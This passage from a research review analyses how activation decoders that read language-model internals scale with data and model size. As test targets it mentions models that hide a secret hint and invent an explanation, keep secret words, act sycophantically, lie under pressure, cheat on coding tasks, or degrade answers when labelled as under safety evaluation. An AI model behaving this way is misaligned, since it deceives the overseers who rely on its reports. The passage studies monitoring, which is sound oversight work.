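Bauer and colleagues see room for significant improvement from scaling up their conversational data, "both in amount and kind". Their experiments support changing the kind of data better than increasing the amount, since the largest single gain came from replacing one set of questions with another. Their chains of thought also came disproportionately from mathematics, which leaves obvious gaps to fill. The weak results on system prompts in stanleytheli's comparison also suggest that the kind of data matters.

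The case for adding more of the same data rests mostly on expectation, because none of the fixed-budget comparisons varied the number of conversational questions while keeping their content the same. The early gains suggest that returns may diminish quickly. A developer could test this by training on a quarter, half and all of the new questions while keeping the total at 50 million tokens. Testing the benefit of variety would be even easier, because the SPQA questions already exist. The developer could replace half of the new questions with SPQA and check whether the decoder recovers its ability to read system prompts without losing its other gains.

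## Predictive concept decoders and other decoders trained on unlabelled text

Bauer and colleagues needed a language model to write each new question, but raw text needs no such preparation, and there is far more of it than any decoder has trained on. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained decoders on up to 144 million tokens of web text before fine-tuning them on questions. The decoder's loss fell steadily, and its accuracy on questions generally rose as the amount of text grew from 9 to 72 million tokens.

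These curves support collecting more unlabelled text, at least up to that point. But they come from an unusual design in which all the information from the activations passes through a narrow bottleneck. Part of the improvement probably comes from the bottleneck learning to pass more information, which would not help an ordinary decoder that reads the activations directly.

### Sixteen concepts per token

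The subject model is the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whose activations contain 4,096 numbers. An encoder holds a list of 32,768 directions, which Huang and colleagues call concepts. At each token, the encoder calculates how strongly the activation expresses each concept, keeps the 16 largest values and sets the rest to zero. It then turns the 16 values back into a vector of the original length:

a′ = W_emb · TopK(W_enc · a + b)

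Here a is the activation from layer 15, W_enc is a matrix with one row per concept, b is a learned offset, TopK keeps the 16 largest values, and W_emb is the matrix that rebuilds a vector from them. The program writes a′ into layer 0 of the decoder, which is a copy of the subject model with a small set of added weights. The decoder also receives a question, but the encoder doesn't, so the concepts it selects can't depend on the question.

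An automated pipeline describes each concept only after training, using the passages that activate it most strongly. For example, it describes one concept as the words "jeans" and "denim" in various contexts. The bottleneck discards information, but it lets a person inspect everything the decoder receives.

Huang and colleagues used this to check a surprising answer. They asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself when it refused a harmful request, and about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description mentioning legal contexts and responsibility. But the same description also covers full stops, which appear in almost any text, so this is weaker support than it seems.

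### Training on web text

Each training example is a passage of 48 tokens, divided into three parts of 16. The subject model reads the first two parts, and the encoder receives its activations over the middle part. The decoder then predicts each token of the last part, with access to the earlier tokens in that part. The first 16 tokens can help the decoder only if attention has carried information from them into the middle activations.

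This is a form of context prediction, but on a larger scale than in the original Activation Oracle. Huang and colleagues count the tokens that pass through the encoder, so 72 million tokens correspond to 4.5 million passages and 72 million predicted tokens. Karvonen and colleagues' context prediction data contained between 6 and 15 million predicted tokens. As in the earlier experiments, more data also means longer training. With 128 passages per update, training takes about 8,800 updates at 18 million tokens and about 70,000 at 144 million.

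| Quantity measured | Training tokens (millions) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the next 16 tokens | Throughout training | Falls steadily |
| Interpretability of the concepts | 18, 36, 72, 144 | Rises, then starts to flatten past about 100 |
| Coverage of user attributes by single concepts | 18, 36, 72, 144 | Rises, then starts to flatten past about 100 |
| Accuracy on questions about new user attributes | 9, 18, 36, 72 | Generally rises, and matches LatentQA from 36 |
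| Recognising a jailbreak | 9, 18, 36, 72 | Tends to rise |
| Revealing the use of a secret hint | 9, 18, 36, 72 | Rises |
| Naming a concept injected into the activations | 9, 18, 36, 72 | Rises |

The loss is the least informative of these measures, because it can fall when the decoder gets better either at reading activations or at modelling language. As with the LatentQA loss curves, only a baseline without activations could distinguish the two.

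Huang and colleagues tried training the decoder to predict the subject model's own token probabilities instead of human-written text, expecting it to learn more about the model. At 18 million tokens, the results were similar or slightly worse, and the interpretability of the concepts levelled off earlier. Bauer and colleagues had a little more success with a related idea, replacing web pages with text the subject model had written.

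### Concept scores flatten

Huang and colleagues evaluate the concepts for interpretability and coverage. To measure interpretability, they randomly sample 400 concepts and give each description to another model, which predicts how strongly the concept will be active at each token of new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. To measure coverage, they check how well the best single concept separates users by attributes such as marital status, for example married users from divorced ones.

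In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts permanently dropped out of the top 16, and coverage fell between 36 and 72 million tokens. An additional training term mostly fixed this by moving each unused concept slightly towards activations that already came close to triggering it. With this term, more than 90 per cent of the concepts were still active at 72 million tokens, and both scores kept rising. The earlier fall in coverage was therefore due to a fault in the training method rather than to the extra data.

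The later flattening is harder to explain. For this design, the only evidence of it is the small gain between the last two of four measurements, at 72 and 144 million tokens. But the curves for related methods also flattened, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

These methods are variants of the sparse autoencoder. The standard version learns to rebuild the activation. With 50 active concepts per token, it did worse than the predictive concept decoder when trained on small amounts of text but overtook it as the amount grew. Two other versions learned to preserve the subject model's predictions instead, and both levelled off much as the predictive concept decoder did. All of these methods used the same text, so more could still be learned from it, and the limit seems to come from training on predictions.

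Huang and colleagues suggest that predicting tokens may be too easy. A few concepts may be enough to predict the next 16 tokens fairly well, so there is little reason to represent the rest of the activation. Rebuilding all 4,096 numbers in the activation is harder, because anything the concepts leave out adds to the error.

### Accuracy on questions

Once training on web text is complete, Huang and colleagues freeze the encoder and fine-tune the decoder on SynthSys, a dataset about what the subject model assumes about its user. In one example, a hidden system message says that the user is a woman, and the user then asks about brain fog. The decoder receives concepts only from the user's message and must choose the assumed gender from four options. The researchers train on 78 attributes and test on two held-out attributes, gender and age. Half of the fine-tuning examples are web text, to reduce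 forgetting.

With little web text, the predictive concept decoder does poorly on the held-out attributes. With 36 million tokens or more, it roughly matches a LatentQA decoder, which reads the activations without a bottleneck. So question-answering accuracy rises with the amount of unlabelled text, though the curve has only four points and the test covers only two attributes, both similar to those in the fine-tuning data.

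Accuracy on questions does not closely follow the quality of the concepts. Huang and colleagues replaced their encoder with the best sparse autoencoder and froze it. At large budgets, the autoencoder's concepts scored as more interpretable than the original encoder's, but the decoder answered questions poorly with them. The decoder needed an encoder trained together with it to answer well. The flattening of the concept scores is therefore weak evidence that accuracy on questions would flatten too.

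An evaluation at 144 million tokens would have helped to settle this, but Huang and colleagues chose the 72-million-token model for all their later experiments because its concepts were the best before the plateau. The curves for questions therefore stop just before the amount of text where the concept scores flatten.

### Better reading or a better bottleneck

After training on 9 million tokens, the encoder may discard much of the information the decoder needs. If it discards less after 36 million, accuracy will rise even if the decoder is no better at interpreting what it receives. A decoder without a bottleneck does not have this problem, so more text would not help it in this way.

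Huang and colleagues tested this by removing the bottleneck after training and giving the decoder the original activations. This raised accuracy on the held-out attributes at 18 million training tokens but lowered it at 36 and 72 million. Without the bottleneck, accuracy did not improve after 18 million tokens. They conclude that the encoder gets better at passing on relevant information as training continues.

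This fits the idea that much of the gain comes from the bottleneck, but it isn't conclusive. The decoder was never trained on raw activations, and longer training on the encoder's output may make it less suited to raw activations as input. Its ability to read activations might have improved without this test detecting it.

A cleaner test would be to train LatentQA decoders, which have no bottleneck, on 9, 18, 36 and 72 million tokens of web text and then fine-tune them all on the same questions. If the decoders trained on more text performed better, that would show that unlabelled text improves a decoder's ability to read activations.

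### Jailbreaks, hints and injected concepts

Huang and colleagues also tested the decoders on three kinds of behaviour that did not appear in training. One was jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful information. They combined three jailbreak templates with 50 forbidden actions and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. On a template that disguises the request as part of a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful action 50 per cent of the time, compared with less than 30 per cent for every other method. The decoder tended to mention the harmful action more often when trained on more web text, though on the most complicated template it started to do so only at around 72 million tokens.

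In the hint test, the user asks for a particular prime number and supplies the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it found the number, the subject model usually invents a clever trick. The decoder with 16 concepts rarely revealed the hint until it had trained on 72 million tokens. The version without the bottleneck also improved with more text, which is the best evidence that the encoder is not the only part that benefits. However, the 50 questions differ only in which prime the user asks for, so they are close to a single prompt, and a sudden gain on one prompt may not carry over to others.

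The third test adds a vector for a concept, such as oceans, to the subject model's activations while the model reads the message "Hi." The decoder has to name the concept, and recovering the text doesn't help because the text contains nothing relevant. With 16 concepts, the decoder improved with training until it matched the version without a bottleneck, and both named the injected concept much more often than LatentQA did. Among the tests that plot performance against training tokens, this one gives the strongest evidence that the decoders read something from the activations other than the words of the prompt.

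In two of the tests, the decoder with 16 concepts clearly succeeded only at the largest budget, so we can't tell whether it would keep improving beyond that. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the jailbreak question and kept the best one for each method and template. This allows a fair comparison between methods, but it makes all the scores somewhat too high.

The LatentQA decoder in these tests trained on the same 72 million tokens and the same questions as the predictive concept decoder. With the bottleneck removed, the two also have the same architecture, yet the predictive concept decoder did much better on jailbreaks, so the way a decoder trained made a large difference even with the same amount of data. Huang and colleagues suggest that training with the bottleneck forces the decoder to attend to finer distinctions.

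### Natural language autoencoders

Another way to avoid labelled questions is to train a model to describe activations in enough detail that they can be rebuilt from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, uses this method. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns those paragraphs back into an activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

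They measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

Both errors are average squared distances. A score of zero means the description is no more useful than guessing the average, and a score of one means perfect reconstruction. The method still needs some machine-written text to start, so a Claude model first writes summaries of passages. Training on these summaries brings the score to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

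The score grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 steps raised it from 0.50 to 0.65, going from 1,000 to 10,000 would raise it to 0.80. Each further gain of 0.15 would take ten times as many steps as the last, and growth would have to slow before long because the score can't exceed one.

Natural language autoencoders are not trained mainly to answer questions, so their training curves are only indirect evidence about activation decoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on information that an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation when the text implies it. On five tests of this kind, scores improved during training for all three subject models, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83 to 86 per cent for Opus 4.6 on a classification test.

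They plot these results against variance explained, which makes the improvement look as if it takes less training than it does. A straight line on such a plot would mean that each further gain takes several times as many training steps. Variance explained is also a poor guide for comparing models. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 had the lowest variance explained throughout, yet it scored best on four of the five tests. The training budgets also differed, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the three curves as a controlled comparison of model sizes.

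The verbalizer made false claims about the text at a substantial and roughly constant rate throughout training, and its writing got steadily worse. A developer who measured only reconstruction would miss both problems.

### From unlabelled text to questions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the Opus 4.6 verbalizer from four points in its training on the question-answering data from LatentQA. For comparison, they trained other copies of Opus 4.6 to reproduce the text before an activation, using between 16,000 and 3 million sequences, and then fine-tuned these on the same questions. The sequences average about 25 tokens, so the totals range from roughly 0.4 to 77 million tokens, and the largest is close to the 72 million that Huang and colleagues used. These decoders have no sparse bottleneck.

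Every decoder that started from a verbalizer beat one trained on the questions alone. But more reinforcement learning did not reliably help. The version before any reinforcement learning, trained only on Claude's summaries, sometimes did better than the later ones. Training on the text before an activation often worked just as well and took less compute.

More of that training could also do harm. On a test about hints in a model's reasoning, the decoders trained on 2 and 3 million sequences tried to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question. Fine-tuning had not removed this behaviour. The failure probably has more to do with the order of training than with a limit on useful data. Karvonen and colleagues trained on context prediction and questions in a single mixture, which gives the decoder less opportunity to settle into one kind of answer. Developers who train in stages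 may need to increase the question data along with the raw text.

Small differences between these decoders may not mean much, because simple changes to a question's wording moved scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction and the question data came from one narrow dataset. Still, the experiment varies the amount of unlabelled text by a factor of nearly 190 and then scores the decoders' answers to questions. Its results are much less regular than Huang and colleagues' loss curve.

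### Text that reproduces an activation

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model that writes examples instead of descriptions. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel. It receives a direction from the subject model's activations and writes a passage intended to produce activations in the same direction. The score is the best match at any token of the passage:

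s(v, x) = max over t of cos(v, hₜ(x))

Here v is the direction, x is the passage, and hₜ(x) is the subject model's activation at token t. The cosine is 1 when v and hₜ(x) point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Anyone can check the result by running the subject model on the passage, without a judge or a trained reconstructor.

The subject model is a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. Supervised training used 8 million examples, half of them ordinary activations from web text and half directions from a sparse autoencoder with about 2 million features. Reinforcement learning then drew from a pool of 941,132 further directions, split evenly between the same two sources.

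This mixture is well suited to testing whether variety helps, but De Schamphelaere and colleagues base all their results on one trained model and report no version with less data or only one source of directions. The paper therefore has no scaling curve for training, despite the word "scaling" in its title. The model is also not trained to answer questions, so even a scaling curve would be indirect evidence.

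A model trained on directions from two sources could also handle directions from others. One test used steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. Given eight of the generated passages, a judge picked the right concept out of ten candidates 95.8 per cent of the time, similar to the 92.8 per cent with a natural language autoencoder. The model had trained only on English web text and features from an English autoencoder, but it also worked on other languages and on computer code. In 12 of 21 new languages and domains, its passages matched the target better than the best passage found by searching up to 10 million tokens in the same language or domain.

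More data may not fix all of its failures. For about 6 per cent of the autoencoder features tested, none of 64 generated passages activated the feature. Rare features were the hardest, and more examples might help with those. But the model also failed on 29 per cent of features related to lists and tables, compared with 0.1 per cent of features about topics. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone may not reveal the context in which such a feature activates. If they are right, any decoder that reads a single direction will do poorly on these features, however long it trains.

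They propose using this kind of training to prepare other decoders, including ones that answer questions, but leave open whether it would help. Fine-tuning natural language autoencoders on questions has had mixed results, which is a reason to test the idea before relying on it.

### The case for scale

In *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (Steinhardt, 2025), Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of both LatentQA and *Predictive Concept Decoders*, makes the general argument for this approach. He proposes choosing a task that an AI assistant can do well only if it has learned something important about another model's internals. Developers would then train the assistant on a large amount of data and use a bottleneck, or a suitable objective, to make what it learned accessible to people. He calls the approach "scalable by design" because developers can keep adding data and compute. With enough data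 and a large enough model, he expects the assistant to understand the other model completely.

He also appeals to the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human insight. Studying neurons and circuits takes researchers' skill and time, whereas a trained assistant depends mainly on data, and the subject model can produce as many activations as needed.

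The curves support a modest version of this argument. Adding web text, up to 72 million tokens, improved answers to questions on three quite different tests of hidden behaviour. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so there is plenty more text to train on. The curves don't support the stronger claim that the assistant approaches complete understanding. Concept scores had begun to flatten by 144 million tokens, and false claims by natural language autoencoders did not become rarer with training.

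The argument also depends on the choice of task. Next-token prediction on web pages only partly meets Steinhardt's condition, because an assistant can rely on its own knowledge of language. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the plateau and say that getting past it may require richer training objectives or better architectures.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), a later plan from the research organisation Transluce, proposes a different objective. The training data consist of short Python programs that run experiments on the subject model, and the assistant learns to predict some of a program's outputs from the others. One program gives the subject model a set of coding tasks with and without a label saying that they are a safety evaluation, then measures whether the quality of the answers drops. Researchers would generate many such programs from published papers, train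 the assistant on them, and fine-tune it to answer questions in ordinary language.

This objective should be harder to satisfy with general knowledge of language, because the answer depends on what a particular model does. Steinhardt also argues that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", since running a program always gives the true result. That prevents label errors but doesn't ensure that the examples are useful. Predicting the next word of a web page also involves no label errors, yet the concept scores still flattened. Scores could flatten again if a million programs all measure similar things, so the plan depends on generating many varied programs.

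The plan is to increase scale in stages, which Steinhardt compares to the progression from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so that the researchers can check at each stage whether they are on track. To measure progress in question answering, each check would have to include questions unlike the training programs, not only the loss on new programs of the same kind.

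## Decoder size and subject size varied separately

An activation decoder and the subject model whose activations it reads can each be made larger. Most researchers start the decoder as a copy of the subject, so both grow together. Pan and colleagues did this with models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did it with three Claude models. Another group gave the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model to a 70-billion-parameter decoder, which described them less accurately than a trained copy of the smaller model did.

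Most of the large decoder's deficit probably comes from translating between the two models, which represent information in different coordinates, so the result does not show that large decoders are bad at reading activations. To find out which size matters, an experimenter has to control for how well the two models match.

### What joint growth can hide

A larger decoder may read activations more accurately, but a larger subject could make them easier or harder to decode. The subject may work out facts that a small model never represents, such as the meaning of an instruction written in code. But it may also hold more information in each vector, or move the relevant information to other layers, which would make the same fact harder to find.

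The invented scores below show how much a joint comparison can conceal.

| | Subject with 8 billion parameters | Subject with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder with 8 billion | 50 | 40 |
| Decoder with 70 billion | 65 | 70 |

An experimenter who enlarges both models sees the score rise from 50 to 70. Writing S(d, s) for the score with decoder size d and subject size s, that gain splits into two parts:

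S(70, 70) − S(8, 8) = [S(70, 8) − S(8, 8)] + [S(70, 70) − S(70, 8)]

Enlarging the decoder first adds 15 points, and then enlarging the subject adds another 5. In the other order, the score falls 10 points with the larger subject and then rises 30 with the larger decoder. In this example, larger subjects are harder to read only for small decoders. If the other two scores had been 70 at the top right and 50 at the bottom left, the whole gain would have come from the subject, but an experiment that enlarged both together would have given the same result.

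If most of the improvement comes from decoder size, a developer can read an existing model better by training a bigger decoder for it. If it comes from the size of the subject, a small, inexpensive decoder may be enough for a very large model.

### The pairings that researchers have tested

The grid marks the main pairings of decoder and subject that researchers have scored.

| Decoder | Subject: 1 billion | 3–4 billion | 8–9 billion | 27–35 billion | 70 billion |
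|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Tested | — | — | — | — |
| 3–4 billion | — | Tested | — | — | — |
| 8–9 billion | — | — | Tested | — | — |
| 27–35 billion | — | — | — | Tested | — |
| 70 billion | — | — | Tested | — | Tested |

Nearly all the work, including that of Pan, Karvonen, Bauer and Huang and their colleagues, uses a decoder the same size as its subject. Much of the research at around 27 billion parameters dates from 2026. One example is the model in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, which writes passages that reproduce an activation rather than answering questions. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* adds at least one more pairing of different sizes, because it replaced a 4-billion-parameter decoder with one of 8 billion. This change only doubled the decoder's size, and it lowered the loss without improving BERTScore.

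Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) paired the 70-billion-parameter decoder with the 8-billion-parameter subject in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. A different group retrained the LatentQA decoder.

The top right of the grid, where a small decoder reads a large subject, would be the most useful part for monitoring the largest models with little compute. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret larger ones, based on the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. Even if that is true, the representations may not be similar enough for a decoder to read easily, and the experiment by Li and colleagues gives a reason for doubt.

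### An outsider with 70 billion parameters

Li and colleagues trained five models as decoders to describe directions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the subject model. The directions were features from a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features per layer. In each example, the decoder received one feature's vector in place of an input token and had to state what kind of text activates that feature. The reference answers came from Neuronpedia, a public collection of feature descriptions.

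The researchers then tested the decoders on 1,550 features left out of training. They also used full activations from web text and differences between activations, two kinds of vector that the decoders had never trained on. To get a difference, they ran the subject on two sentences that differ in one fact and subtracted one activation from the other.

For the held-out features, a judge model scored each description against the reference from 0 to 1. For all three kinds of vector, a simulator model read the description and predicted how strongly each token of a text would match the vector. The simulator score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The table gives all scores multiplied by 100, with standard errors of 1 point or less.

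| Decoder | Features, judge | Features, simulator | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
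| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Description of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

On held-out features, the better of the two 70-billion-parameter decoders almost matches the subject's own copy. On full activations it is 16 points behind, and it even trails the untrained copy, which has had no practice at the task. (The untrained copy's score is somewhat generous, because the researchers inserted the vector at five different strengths and kept the best result.)

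The two rows for the 70-billion-parameter model suggest why. Its activations are longer vectors than those of the 8-billion-parameter model, so it needs a projection, a matrix that converts the smaller model's activations to its own length. Li and colleagues started the projection from random numbers in one version. In the other, they first fitted it on web text so that the converted activations were close to the large model's own. This change alone raised the score on full activations by 21 points, more than the remaining gap between the large decoder and the small one, so a better projection might close that gap.

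The random version had a second disadvantage because Li and colleagues trained the large model with LoRA and applied the same restriction to the projection. Training could adjust the random matrix but not freely replace it. Qwen3-8B also started with a random projection, but its training could change every number in it. The low scores in the random row are therefore poor evidence about the effect of model size.

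Qwen3-8B is the more informative comparison because it has the same number of parameters as the subject, 8 billion. It scores 21.1 on full activations, while the subject's own copy scores 49.7, and a grid that recorded only sizes would not show this 29-point difference. Llama-3-8B, a separate model closely related to the subject, does as well as the subject itself. Similar activations evidently help, and the decoder need not be the same model as the subject. Li and colleagues find the same pattern when they plot performance against the similarity between the two models' activations.

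A larger decoder also has little room to improve on the held-out features. The Neuronpedia descriptions that the decoders learned from score only 43.3 with the simulator, slightly below the best trained decoders. The quality of these descriptions may limit the decoders, in which case extra parameters would not help.

A fairer test of decoder size would make every decoder translate activations from a different model family. An experimenter could use several sizes of Qwen3 to read Llama-3.1-8B, first fitting each projection on the same text and then training every decoder in the same way. If scores rose with decoder size, that would be much better evidence that larger decoders read better, although larger Qwen models might also represent text more as Llama does. Measuring how similar their activations are to Llama's would help to rule that out.

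### How few examples a matched decoder needs

Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on smaller samples of the features. With 1,024 features per layer (about 32,000 in all, or 0.8 per cent of the training set), the Llama decoder reached 71 to 89 per cent of its final score, depending on the measure, and the Qwen decoder reached 24 to 66 per cent. The next table converts these percentages into scores, using the results in the table above as the final scores.

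| Measure | Llama, 0.8% of features | Llama, all | Qwen, 0.8% of features | Qwen, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, judge | 54 | 76 | 25 | 70 |
| Features, simulator | 36 | 45 | 10 | 41 |
| Full activations | 44 | 50 | 10 | 21 |
| Differences | 26 | 32 | 8 | 12 |

The matched decoder needs very little data. With about 32,000 examples, it beats the nearest-feature method on three of the four measures, even though that method searches the full training set. On full activations, it also beats the 70-billion-parameter decoder trained on all the data.

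More training data helps an outside decoder catch up, but mainly on the kind of vector it trains on. By the judge's scores, Qwen's deficit shrinks from 29 points to 6 on held-out features, but only from 34 to 29 on full activations. The amount of training data can therefore change the apparent effect of decoder size. An outside decoder might seem far worse with 32,000 examples but nearly as good with a hundred times as many, provided that it is tested on familiar vectors.

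### Reversing the roles

Llama might be the better decoder whichever model it reads. To check this, Li and colleagues made Qwen3-8B the subject and trained both models to predict the results of two kinds of experiment on it.

One task was activation patching. The experimenter gives the subject "Paris is the capital of" and replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding part from "Rome is the capital of". The decoder receives the replacement vector and predicts whether the subject's answer will change, and to what. Qwen's prediction was exactly right 64.0 per cent of the time and Llama's 54.1 per cent. Without training, Qwen scored 5.0 per cent. Llama is therefore not better at every such task, and the model decoding its own activations did better.

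The other experiment used multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the decoder had to predict how the subject's answer would change without the hint. Qwen scored 83.4 per cent and Llama 58.1. This 25-point gap is larger than the one in the first experiment, but it has less to do with reading activations, because a decoder can do the task from the text of the question, and a copy of the subject has much the same tendency to follow hints as the subject.

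### When the decoder shares the subject's quirk

A decoder can also be too similar to the model it reads. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) reports that Fornasiere and colleagues built activation decoders from two versions of OLMo-2, an open model family. One version had been trained to fixate on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each decoder under-detected the fixation of the model it was built from but still detected the other model's. The researchers saw the same pattern with 20 secret-word models.

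A decoder initialized from a model with the fixation may treat it as normal and fail to report it. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this in their secret-keeping tests by training the decoder from the original model and using it to read modified versions. The decoder represents information in nearly the same way as the subject, but it was not trained on the secret. An auditor who has only the suspect model can't do this. Her best choice might be a decoder trained from a closely related model that predates the suspicious training. A decoder from another model family would avoid the blind spot, but it would have to learn how the subject's representations map to its own.

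A decoder that is a copy of its subject therefore has an advantage on ordinary questions about a text but a disadvantage on questions about its own quirks. An experiment on size should keep the same relationship between decoder and subject in every cell of the grid, and preferably test both kinds of question.

### A new recipe for a 27-billion-parameter subject

Transluce's list of publications dates *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models* (Choi, Huang and colleagues) to 20 August 2026. A trillion parameters is about 14 times the largest size in the grid. If the decoder starts as a copy of its subject, as most do, scaling up only extends the grid's diagonal, where decoder and subject are the same size.

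One of the decoders from that project reads Qwen3.6-27B, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes its recipe and uses it for comparison. The decoder takes activations from every layer and trained on 22.6 million tokens, about a third of the original Activation Oracle's 65 million if both figures count the same things. The mixture has four parts:

| Training task | Share of the mixture |
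|---|---|
| User modelling (questions about the person talking to the subject) | 37.5% |
| Context prediction | 37.5% |
| Predicting the subject's response | 20% |
| Predicting its next reasoning step | 5% |

So a quarter of the mixture concerns what the subject is about to do, which the original recipe hardly covered. Bauer and colleagues made a similar change when they wrote questions about the next part of a chain of thought.

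*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* scored this decoder on five kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. The paper is mainly about a different method, an "observer", which is the subject model itself with a small set of added weights, trained to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate role. The observer has the whole conversation in its context and receives no copied vectors.

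| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Subject model trained to be honest | 0.864 |
| A more capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation decoder | 0.796 |
| Asking the subject model directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

The activation decoder did slightly worse than an outside model that only read the transcript. The decoder was trained on a new mixture and the subject was larger, but the comparison includes only one decoder and one subject, so the result can't be attributed to either change.

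The two lowest-scoring models, Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super, are both larger than the subject. Their scores seem to repeat the finding that a model is best at reading itself, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because another model that was not the subject reached 0.828 without training on the observer's data. The two models may already have been worse at judging, or training on another model's behaviour may have made them worse. Their scores before that training would help to distinguish these possibilities.

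In the paper, the observer's AUC rose smoothly with the number of fine-tuning examples, at first in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Training on an equal mix of two tasks gave an AUC of 0.904, compared with 0.878 for training only on predictions of future behaviour and 0.890 for training only on hidden traits, such as a persona set by an invisible system prompt. So variety helped a little on a 27-billion-parameter model too, though the observer reads far more than a few copied activations.

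After training the observer, the researchers tested every method again on the retrained subject. The observer's score fell slightly, from 0.907 to 0.899, but each of the other methods, including the activation decoder, did better on average. The subject had the same number of parameters as before, but training may have made its internal representations easier to decode. Its behaviour had also changed, and the outside model reading transcripts improved too, from 0.828 to 0.848, so some of the misbehaviour may have become more obvious. If the representations did become clearer, how readable a subject is depends on its training as well as its size, and two subjects of different sizes usually differ in both.

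### Four decoders that do not form a size curve

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model*, tested four decoders of 8 to 27 billion parameters on the same task. All four follow the recipe of Karvonen and colleagues. Two are the original decoders for Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, one is a community-trained decoder for Gemma-3-27B, and Torrielli and colleagues trained the one for Qwen3.6-27B. Because the decoders also differ in base model and in who trained them, differences in their results may not be due to size alone.

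The task is Taboo, with 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three phrasings of the question, which gives 6,000 samples for each decoder. The researchers scored each decoder both on answers it wrote freely and on its choice among the 20 words, determined by comparing the probabilities it assigned to them.

| Decoder and subject | Free answer, % correct | Choice of 20 words, % correct | Depth of the layer read |
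|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4 | 64.6 | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4 | 53.3 | 75% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7 | 59.0 | 25% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3 | 55.0 | 75% |

When the decoders answer freely, the larger Qwen decoder scores 18 points lower than the smaller one, while the larger Gemma decoder scores 22 points higher. When they choose from 20 words, both larger decoders do worse. A line fitted to the four decoders' scores would depend mainly on which family supplied which size and on how the researchers scored the answers.

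The models within each family differ in more than size. Qwen3.6 and Gemma-3 are later generations than Qwen3 and Gemma-2 and were trained on different data, and Qwen3.6-27B uses hybrid attention, which required changes to the training code. The secret-keeping subjects also came from different research groups. Torrielli and colleagues trained the larger ones and mixed in ordinary chat data, which may have affected how strongly each model represents its secret word.

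The effect of layer choice could easily be mistaken for an effect of size. The Qwen3.6-27B decoder was right 6 per cent of the time when it read from halfway through the subject and 41 per cent when it read from three-quarters of the way through. If the researchers had used the depth that suits Qwen3-8B, the larger decoder would have looked almost incapable of the task. They therefore chose the best of three depths for every decoder except Qwen3-8B, for which they kept the original setting.

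A decoder's free answers also depend on which words it tends to produce, not only on what it can read from the activations. Almost every wrong free answer named none of the 20 words. The decoder wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", or wrote nothing, which happened in 14 per cent of the Qwen3.6-27B answers. When the same decoders had to choose from the list, they found the right word in a third to a half of these failed cases. In those cases the information had reached the decoder, but a generic word was a more probable answer. The gap between the two Qwen decoders therefore shrinks from 18 points to 11 when both choose from the list.

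Like the original Taboo test, this one uses only 20 secret words, which limits its precision. Accuracy differs by a factor of ten between some words, so the 4-point drop between the Gemma decoders could easily be chance. Measuring how accuracy changes with size would require several model sizes from one generation of one family, subjects trained on the same conversations, a layer chosen separately for each, and many more secret words.

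### Confidence in larger decoders

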